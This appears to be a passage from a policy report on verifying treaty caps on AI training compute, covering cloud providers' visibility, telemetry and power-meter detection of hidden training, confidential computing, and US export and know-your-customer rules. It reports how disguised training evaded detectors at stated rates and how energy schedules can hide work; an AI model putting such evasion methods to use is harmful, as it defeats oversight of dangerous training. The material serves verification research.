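Several parts of these systems would suit computing. A state could require companies to keep records in a standard form, submit monthly reports based on those records, and let inspectors check the reports against them. It could accept responsibility for every chip on its territory, whoever owned it, as it does for uranium. If inspectors could not verify the state's account, that could also have consequences, even without proof that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

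Computing is easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because a data center's total capacity can be calculated from its register of chips. A site with 10,000 chips can supply at most 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At Tokai, the expected amount of plutonium was an estimate of how much the spent fuel had contained.

Missing chip-hours are harder to trace than missing uranium because used chip-hours leave no stock to count. Uranium missing from the books must still be somewhere, so staff can recount the stock, sample the waste tanks, scrape out the glove boxes or dig up the dump. Suppose the cloud provider's records cover 80 million of the 87.6 million available chip-hours. The other 7.6 million may have been idle time, or a run whose logs somebody deleted. Electricity readings might rule out idle time, but they could not identify the job.

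A finished run leaves a model behind, and perhaps copies saved along the way. Inspectors who found these could show that the run took place. But the customer can copy the model to another country in a few hours and delete the original, so a search that finds nothing proves very little. A verifier also cannot rerun part of the job, as compute accounting requires, if the customer has destroyed the code, the data and the saved copies.

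Occasional inspections would also achieve less at data centers than at chemical plants. A chemical plant that switched to making a nerve agent would need different equipment and safety measures, and its pipes might hold traces that inspectors could sample. A data center can switch from a forbidden run to a permitted job within minutes on the same machines, so inspectors who came a week later would see nothing unusual.

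In nuclear safeguards, inspectors weigh the material and compare the result with the records. For computing, the records would be most of the evidence, and the company under suspicion would usually have written them. An agreement on computing would therefore need rules that the nuclear model lacks. The most important is that someone outside the company must receive a copy of the records during the computing run.

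## What can a data-center operator see of its customers' work?

An outside body can only receive records that somebody keeps. Which company keeps them and how much they reveal depend on what the customer buys. The customer may rent floor space for its own machines, a whole machine, part of a machine, a service that trains models, or access to an existing model. With each step along this list, the provider does more of the work itself and usually sees more.

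*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how governments could regulate AI developers through cloud companies, surveys what providers record. It relies on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. Providers know which chips a customer ordered and for how many hours, because they bill for them, and these figures are hard for the customer to falsify. They also have names, addresses and payment details, which customers can fake. For maintenance, they measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally do not inspect or keep the customer's code and data.

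### What each type of service reveals

A colocation operator sees the least. Besides the meter readings and the visitor log, it knows when equipment arrives and leaves and, if it also sells the internet connection, how much data passes through. It may not know how many chips are in a customer's cabinets. With the customer's consent, it could count the machines, note their serial numbers and fit more precise meters. It could also ask for the customer's usage logs, but it would be relying on the customer's own records. The operator cannot see what software is running or who is using the machines remotely.

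When a customer rents whole machines, the provider owns them, so it knows exactly which chips the customer has and for how long. It also runs the network, so it can measure traffic between machines, and most servers contain a small separate controller that reports temperature, power and faults. But the customer installs the operating system and controls everything that runs on it, so the provider cannot see the customer's files, memory or code. The provider could ask the customer to run a monitoring program, but a dishonest customer could tamper with it. When the customer returns the machine, the provider normally wipes the disks, which destroys any evidence on them.

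A virtual machine is a simulated computer created by the cloud provider's own software, called a hypervisor. By default the provider knows when each virtual machine started and stopped, which chips it used, how much storage it had and how much data it exchanged. If the customer agrees, the provider can also install a monitoring program or examine a copy of the disk. Without consent, the provider could often still copy the customer's disk or memory, because the hypervisor controls the machine, but contracts and internal access rules forbid staff to do so. A host state could override those rules by law. Doing the same for a colocation operator would not give it access, because it doesn't have the passwords to its customers' computers.

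With a managed training service, the customer supplies code and data, and the provider's software starts the machines, runs the job, saves the model and shuts the machines down. The provider's records therefore show that the job was a training job, when it began and ended, how many chips it used and often some of the settings. If the customer is adapting one of the provider's models, the provider also knows which model it started from and how much data it used. The provider needs the customer's permission to read the code or test the finished model, and it cannot know whether the customer will take that model elsewhere and continue training it.

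Customers who only want answers from a finished model send requests to the provider, which runs the model on its own chips. The provider knows which model answered and how much computing it used. The text of every request passes through its systems, so it can screen for misuse, although some business contracts limit how long it may keep the text. The provider cannot see what the customer does with the answers, or who typed the request if it came through another company's app. This service is the easiest to account for under a cap on training runs, because the customer never controls a chip. If an agreement also restricted dangerous uses of existing models, the provider would have to account for what customers asked.

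### Signals that do not require reading files

A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have performed, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and by each chip's top speed. Reaching the MIRI draft's training limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A provider could therefore tell that a customer who rented less than that had not exceeded the limit on the provider's chips, without knowing anything about the customer's work.

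The same calculation cannot show whether a larger customer carried out a forbidden run. A customer that rented 2,000 chips for 60 days had 2.9 million chip-hours, enough to reach the limit ten times. It could have used them for one forbidden run, for dozens of permitted ones, or to answer requests. Measuring how busy the chips were would give a better estimate of the amount of computation, but would not identify the job.

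According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a very large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them in regular patterns and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers the public's requests exchanges data with the outside all day, and its load rises and falls with demand. Storage activity can also hint at training, since training jobs usually read a large dataset and save a copy of the unfinished model at intervals. Each of these signs can have an explanation other than training. For example, a company that runs a finished model over millions of archived documents also keeps its chips busy and has little outside traffic.

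Providers could also use the network to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers but not the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, and the verifier would need physical access but no access to the code. This would suit a company that sells answers from its own models, but it would be less welcome to customers who rent machines because they can use them for anything.

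### How accurately can software recognise training?

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites early research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, so accuracy may be lower on customers' jobs. The paper also warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

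*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the chip. Their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On chips it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4% accurate for undisguised jobs.

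Almost 62% of the jobs tested were training, and the result would be less reassuring where training is rarer. The software wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs and only 20 were training, the same error rates would produce about 50 flags, 30 of them wrong. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider could raise the threshold for flagging a job to spare legitimate customers, while a regulator looking for secret training might prefer to accept more false alarms.

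Customers who want to mislead the operator can lower the figures it sees. Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in 20 ways over five rounds, improving their detection software after each round. When tested on new types of disguise, the software was right 95% of the time on average. It caught only 43% to 87% of training that was disguised with knowledge of how the software worked. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, but the largest machines in the test had eight chips, and a run that matters to a treaty would use thousands.

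The readings must also be genuine. A provider can take readings from a virtual machine using software the customer does not control. But a customer who rents the whole machine controls that software, and an operator under suspicion controls all the software. Rahman and Tajdari say an outside inspector would need chips that protect and sign their own readings. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), such chips could increase confidence that a report came from the hardware under supervision.

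#### Measuring from outside the machine

An inspector can measure a machine's electricity supply instead of relying on data from the machine itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from.

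The researchers then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, software that had learned from the others caught at least 99% of cases. For the fourth, it caught only 48% to 88%, until an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. Each disguise slowed training by between 28% and 69%, which might seriously deter a customer in a hurry, though a government that badly wanted the model might pay for more chips. The method needs physical access and probably continuous supervision of the site, so a colocation operator could install the probes more easily than a foreign inspectorate.

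Software of this kind has to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. On one H200, this caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip at a 10,000-chip site behaved like this, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day.

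This approach depends on the original recordings, which the inspector has to make on the operator's chips. If the recordings leave out some of the permitted work, the constant alarms may make the mistake obvious. But an operator who tampers with the recordings can make the system miss hidden training. Inspectors can run a known training job to check that the alarm still works, although in Kimpson's tests this exposed only some of the failures. All the jobs in those tests used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

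A meter on the building's main supply would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the power pattern of a large training run, in which all the chips compute and then pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no such run, but combining a whole day's readings reduced this to roughly one in a thousand days. With the strongest disguise they tried, 13% of day-long runs still went undetected. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

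The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Electricity companies commonly bill on readings taken every 15 or 30 minutes, so a host state could not use existing billing records. Other machinery or software that repeats a cycle about once a second can also cause false alarms. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform in one.

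#### Recognising a job and measuring its size

A cap limits the size of a run, and power readings are much worse at measuring size than at recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared computation a perfectly accurate power meter could miss. It could miss some because the energy needed for one calculation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings. If a declared job could have used anything from 80 to 120 units of energy and the meter shows 120, the inspector cannot tell whether the job ran inefficiently or ran efficiently alongside undeclared work that used the other 40 units.

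Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that an energy meter could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because a chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) This is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule built to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. When the inspector could rerun the declared work and every other restriction considered was in place, the ceiling fell to 5.9%.

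If the 5.9% figure also applied to a ten-megawatt site with 10,000 chips, more than five million chip-hours a year could go undetected by a power meter, enough for about 18 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. The meter could still reveal training at a site that claimed to do none, but it would be of little help in finding a forbidden run at a site that legitimately trains small models all year.

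*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers also ask large customers what they intend to run, compare the answers with the signals, and investigate if the software's result is inconclusive. A false alarm would then lead to a conversation before anyone reported the customer to a regulator.

### Confidential computing

Customers who do not want to rely on a provider's promise not to read their data can use confidential computing. The main processor and, in recent Nvidia models, the AI chip each set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Other software, including the provider's hypervisor, cannot read the data inside, and the hardware encrypts data entering or leaving. A provider that received a court order for the customer's data could truthfully reply that it was unable to read the data. The provider would still know how many chips the customer had used,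 for how long and with how much power.

The same hardware can also produce evidence of which software has started in the protected area. It calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expected, and sends its secrets only if the two match. The customer could also show this signed statement, called an attestation, to the provider, a ministry or a foreign inspector.

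Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could use this to test each other's models. The protected area would run only code that both had approved, and neither would see the other's sensitive data. To check compliance with a cap on training, the approved code might count the calculations in each run and report only the total. The host state would learn whether the run had stayed under the limit without receiving the model or the training data.

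The fingerprint only identifies the software, so someone must have already examined that software to know what it does. Many training programs can train either a small model or a huge one, and their fingerprint might be the same in both cases. An attestation also covers only the chips that produced it. A customer renting 2,000 chips could supply valid attestations for only 1,000 of them, so the provider would have to compare the attestations with its billing records.

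Inspectors would also have to trust the hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, which might extract the signing key and forge statements. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually give more precise verification than any other method they consider, but that insecure chips might have to be replaced first. They also see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem. China, for instance, might not accept a statement that depended on a key held by an American manufacturer.

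If a state did nothing about confidential computing, its providers would become less and less able to answer questions about their customers' work. The state could instead let large customers use confidential computing on condition that they hand over the attestations.

### Legal limits on looking

Cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality but commonly allow disclosure that the law requires, and *Governing Through the Cloud* found that providers already share records in response to enforceable government requests. A provider that searched a customer's files because of a foreign inspector's request that had no legal force would risk being sued and would probably lose other customers.

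Data-protection law places few limits on a record that a firm rented 2,000 chips for two months, but it can restrict training data and people's requests to a chatbot much more, because these may contain a lot of personal information. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a cloud company may handle such information for a customer only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise.

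Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a company that gives inspectors its code or model cannot make it secret again if it leaks. Trade-secret laws generally allow disclosure that another law compels, so the company's fear of theft is often a bigger obstacle than the law. Rahman and Tajdari present their nine readings as a way to avoid this problem, since the readings contain no code, models or data. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. A probe sensitive enough to recognise training could therefore also be useful to a spy. Customers would have good reason to insist that the raw recordings stay in the building and that inspectors receive only the result.

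### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft ran into these limits when it investigated how one of its customers, Israel's defence ministry, used its cloud service, Azure. The company's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) appeared in May 2025, after employees and the public had raised concerns about the war in Gaza. It reported that Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

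On 6 August, The Guardian, citing several people, reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid such use. On 15 August, the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants, because the report had made additional and more precise allegations.

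Six weeks later, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained the decision in a published message to employees (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The reviewers had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

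So at least some of the evidence was in Microsoft's own records. The company's May review had not connected it with a violation, and the second review did so only after journalists had told the company what to look for. If the Dutch government had asked Microsoft in June 2025 how the Israeli ministry was using storage in the Netherlands, Microsoft would probably have repeated its reassuring answer from May. That answer would have been honest, and the government could have passed it on to other countries in good faith.

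Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* reports that Covington & Burling later finished its work without changing these findings. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, the investigators never accessed customer content. They could therefore establish that the ministry had used the storage and AI services, but could not check for themselves what the stored files contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* calls this a major gap. Microsoft responded to the affair by announcing stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies, as well as an anonymous channel for reporting misuse, but neither measure involves opening a customer's files.

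## What do know-your-customer rules require of cloud companies?

Microsoft knew that its customer was Israel's defence ministry, but other cloud companies may have only a company name, an email address and a payment card. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require sellers to identify their customers and those customers' owners, and to keep records. They began in banking, to keep out criminals' money. The United States has gone furthest in applying such rules to computing, chiefly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying.

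### American plans before November 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify every foreign customer. They would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and IP addresses, and check them well enough to believe that the customer was who it claimed to be. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or, whatever their stake, had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same, so buying through a reseller would not have kept a customer anonymous.

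Besides verifying customers' identities, a provider would have had to report a training run if it knew that a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the run's dates and an estimate of the computation. The department planned to define "large" later. The presidential order behind this part of the proposal had provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, so the reports would have covered very few runs.

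President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order from his first term still called for customer identification, but the department seems never to have issued a final rule. In January 2026, Democratic Representative Gottheimer (2026) drafted a bill that would give the department 180 days to write one. The bill's stated purpose is to find out whether certain foreign entities are using US data centers to train AI models. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and, if a customer was associated with a listed entity, pass the results to US intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The bill would not require providers to ask about training or collect other information on how customers use their services, although the department would have to describe that use to Congress.

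In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, revised its policy on licensing sales of certain advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. It also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. A Chinese cloud company that bought the chips would be screening its own customers for the US government. It would only have to keep out unauthorized users, so it would have no reason to record what authorized users did, and American officials could not inspect its records without China's consent.

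Neither measure dealt with Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power to control such rentals, and the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. BIS supported the bill, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert by the American law firm WilmerHale. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and BIS went ahead without it. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

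### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) said its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export restrictions. The agency added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

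An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes the trade that BIS had in mind. As the United States tightened controls on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers, and data centers there rented computing to Chinese companies. The earlier controls applied to the chips, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also notes that Chinese companies could still rent capacity abroad.

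The main provision applies to chip suppliers. A company that exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data center that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million units of computing power. The countries are Macau and 22 states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

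#### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. It equals the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group.

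It takes about 758 H100s to pass the 12 million threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five 72-chip racks, would also be enough. At the ten-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s, customers from the listed countries could use about 7.5% of the chips before the rule applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 but never put into practice, would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

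The threshold can be converted into the number of operations in a training run. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of their peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform some 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

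That is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit, which these chips would reach in about 39 days. It is less than a quarter of 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the revoked American order. The total would also double if the customer trained entirely in 8-bit numbers, because the same TPP would allow twice as many operations, though each would be less precise.

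TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese firm that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would exceed it, although at 40% utilization it could perform only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. A firm that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below it, but at the same utilization could perform 2.6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. This may suit a government that mainly wants to slow a rival's developers, but an agreement capping the size of training runs would also have to account for the length of the rental.

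#### Whose access counts

BIS adds up the access of all companies from the listed countries at a data center, so 20 Chinese customers with 40 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. It also adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. The links may be digital as well as physical, so splitting Chinese customers between two linked buildings doesn't lower the total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

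A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm is therefore covered, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. BIS also expects data centers to find out whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer "directly or indirectly", a requirement quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The requirement has no equivalent of the 25% threshold in the 2024 proposal, so an operator could not safely ignore a Chinese investor with 15% of a customer's shares. It would have to judge for itself whether that investor had control.

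The rule also covers work that customers do for others. Under BIS's reading, a seller may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data center is renting chips to a customer from an unlisted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies the company with models. If a Dutch software firm with no Chinese owners rented 1,000 H100s and trained a model for a client in Shenzhen, the data center operator's ownership checks would find nothing wrong. The operator would learn about the client only by asking the Dutch firm what the chips were for.

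#### When the data center cannot answer

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the seller must now obtain enough information from the foreign data center about how it checks its customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data center will not or cannot provide it, this counts as a warning sign, and the seller is presumed to know of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

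For example, an American server maker that is about to ship 2,000 H200s to an operator in Portugal might ask for the results of the operator's customer checks. The operator supplies them for its direct customers, but one of these is a reseller that has rented 900 chips and keeps its own client list secret. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the reseller's clients alone could exceed the threshold. The server maker can press for the names, persuade the operator to rent the reseller fewer chips, apply for a licence or cancel the sale. If it ships the chips without doing any of these, it cannot later use its ignorance of the clients as a defence.

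In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to prove that Albania knew about the mines, whereas BIS presumes that the seller knows and leaves the seller to remove the doubt. This presumption applies to companies under US law and does not make Portugal responsible for anything. It might still lead to customers being identified where the duties discussed for host states often would not, because an operator that wants more chips has a commercial reason to collect its customers' names.

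Colocation operators may not know who is renting the machines in their data centers. So a seller delivering servers to one of these data centers might be unable to satisfy BIS, even if the operator is willing to help.

#### Chips that are already installed

The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center abroad starts to provide access above the threshold on chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its authorization. WilmerHale points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that took no part in importing them. American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt. Sellers must now warn their buyers about these requirements, according to a second article in the National Law Review, so an operator will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the rule.

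Data centers already providing "significant" computing to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" here, but it presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

Another part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a greater risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as their supplier reports to BIS each month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They would be valuable for checking a host state's declared capacity, but they go to the US government.

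BIS is also putting pressure on host governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a news report, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions. The United States would in effect be judging whether host states had been diligent enough, though no treaty obliges them to be. A few days earlier, Malaysia had announced that its data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

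#### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company that rented 5,000 H100s in Virginia would not trigger it, though other US restrictions might stop the rental. The 2024 proposal would have covered this customer, and Gottheimer's bill would too. The US government currently requires stricter checks on the foreign customers of a data center in Lisbon than on those of one in Virginia. Other parties to an AI agreement could reasonably object to identifying their customers while American data centers face looser requirements.

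The rule also exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses which products a shop shows its visitors, but the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. Recommender systems also have to be trained, so an operator could not confirm that a customer qualified just by detecting that it was training a model. The operator would probably have to rely on what the customer told it.

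### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS told cloud companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not apply to renting out computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity does not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale says the new rule on remote access appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It adds that BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests the agency thought it needed a new law.

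BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips, not services. Its rules have long treated a change in how somebody uses a controlled item abroad as a transfer, and it can argue that serving a Chinese customer on chips bought for somebody else is such a change. This argument is strongest for chips sold after 19 November 2026, because their buyers know the conditions when they accept them. It is weaker for a data center that bought its chips years ago for the same customers it serves now, because their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not specified which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

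BIS also claims much of this trade was already illegal. Since October 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS now says this always covered chips in data centers where a Chinese company rented more than half of the computing, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers contestable, and the National Law Review mocks them. A supplier that had relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 would have a strong argument that it could not have known it needed a licence.

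The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a court may not settle the question soon, and a company might have to wait until BIS tried to punish it before raising the question in court. Until then, a host state that used these checks to explain its data centers would be relying on record-keeping that a court or a new administration could end. BIS used the same rule to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which was less than two years old.

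### What Europe, China and India require

The European Union puts its main duty on the model's developer. Under the AI Act, a developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The Act does not require the cloud company to identify the developer or report the run. A foreign customer could train such a model in a European data center without notifying anyone if it did not offer the model in Europe.

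EU law does make some other internet businesses check their customers. Companies that sell domain names must verify who registers them, and online marketplaces must identify the traders who use them. However, one of the EU's more relevant duties for cloud companies is to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European or national law. This duty comes from the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. A European operator might therefore hesitate to share customer records with an American chip supplier that must be ready to pass them on to BIS.

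China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies to obtain customers' true identities before providing cloud services or colocation, which means hosting customers' own servers. Its cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The Chinese government could therefore find out who had rented a machine more easily than many other governments could. But these laws are meant to catch fraud and protect networks, and they do not require providers to report how much computing a customer used for training.

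India's rules come closest to what a host state would need. In 2022 the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, ordered data centers and cloud companies to keep validated customer names, addresses and contact details for at least five years after the customer leaves. They must also record the rental dates, the customer's ownership pattern and its purpose in hiring the service. Customers state this purpose themselves, and an entry such as "software development" could cover anything from a shop's website to a forbidden training run. Still, if the stated purpose proved false, investigators could confront the customer with its written statement.

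### Identity, ownership and volume, but not use

Suppose the ten-megawatt site is in Portugal and the November rule works perfectly there. The operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese-owned company, 6,000 to a Japanese one and the other 3,300 to a Portuguese university. It has traced the owners of each customer, and its billing records show how many chips each one rented and for how many hours. A year later, another state claims that someone at the site broke the MIRI draft's limit in March.

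The checks would have told the operator most about the Chinese company, which had the fewest chips but was the customer that mattered under American law. At 40% utilization, that company would have needed about six weeks to reach the limit, so Portugal could clear it from the billing records if it had rented the chips only for March. The Japanese company could have reached the limit in five days and the university in nine, but the operator had screened them only to confirm that nobody in a listed country owned or controlled them. Portugal would know whom to ask, which is much more than it could learn from a building permit and a meter reading. To find out whether there had been a forbidden run, it would need the customers' own records or technical signals that operators seldom keep.

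The Portuguese government might not have the names at first. The operator collected them for its American supplier, which holds them for BIS. The rule gives the Portuguese government no right to a copy, so Portugal would need its own law to demand one from the operator.

Customers' names and owners would be most useful for finding firms that divide their work among providers. If four subsidiaries of one Chinese firm each rented 700 H100s from a different cloud provider in a different country, all four providers would be below the American threshold. Together the chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The subsidiaries might connect the sites to train one model, and BIS could argue that this made them "linked data centers", but none of the providers could see the connection. The providers' records of customer ownership would all lead to the same parent company, so somebody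 who held all four sets could add up the chips and ask the parent what it had done with them. The November rule leaves those records with the four providers and their suppliers, and BIS would see them together only if it asked for all of them.

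## How reliable is customer identification?

Records from four providers will lead back to one parent company only if all four checked their customers properly. There seems to be no published test of how often cloud companies' checks succeed. The best evidence comes from finance, where governments have required customer identification for much longer, both from banks and from firms that set up companies for other people.

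### Buying an anonymous company

A shell company exists on paper but does little or no business. Criminals can use one to move money if nobody can trace its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore expects governments to require firms that sell shell companies to identify their buyers.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether firms that sell shell companies follow customer identification rules. In 2011 and 2012, when they first ran the test, the researchers posed as 21 invented customers and sent 7,456 emails requesting an anonymous company to 3,771 firms in about 180 countries, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP. Some of the customers seemed harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials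 or terrorist financiers.

In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. At the 22% rate, a customer who collected ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one firm that asked for no documents. Some firms might have asked later, before completing a sale, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) found that firms in tax havens obeyed customer identification rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Firms in poor countries also sometimes did better than those in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same weakness in the OECD among 1,639 firms, some of which had received emails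 mentioning international law or the penalties for breaking it. EGAP's summary suggests that compliance depends heavily on how vigilantly the local government regulates and audits the firms. If so, a wealthy state that never audits its cloud companies may know less about those companies' customers than a poorer state that does.

The firms did not check more carefully when the danger was obvious, either. When an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the US tax authority, firms were less likely to offer an anonymous company, but also less likely to ask for the right documents. Both can happen if more firms don't reply. Firms also complied less often when offered extra money, which is worrying for computing because a customer planning a forbidden run would presumably pay well.

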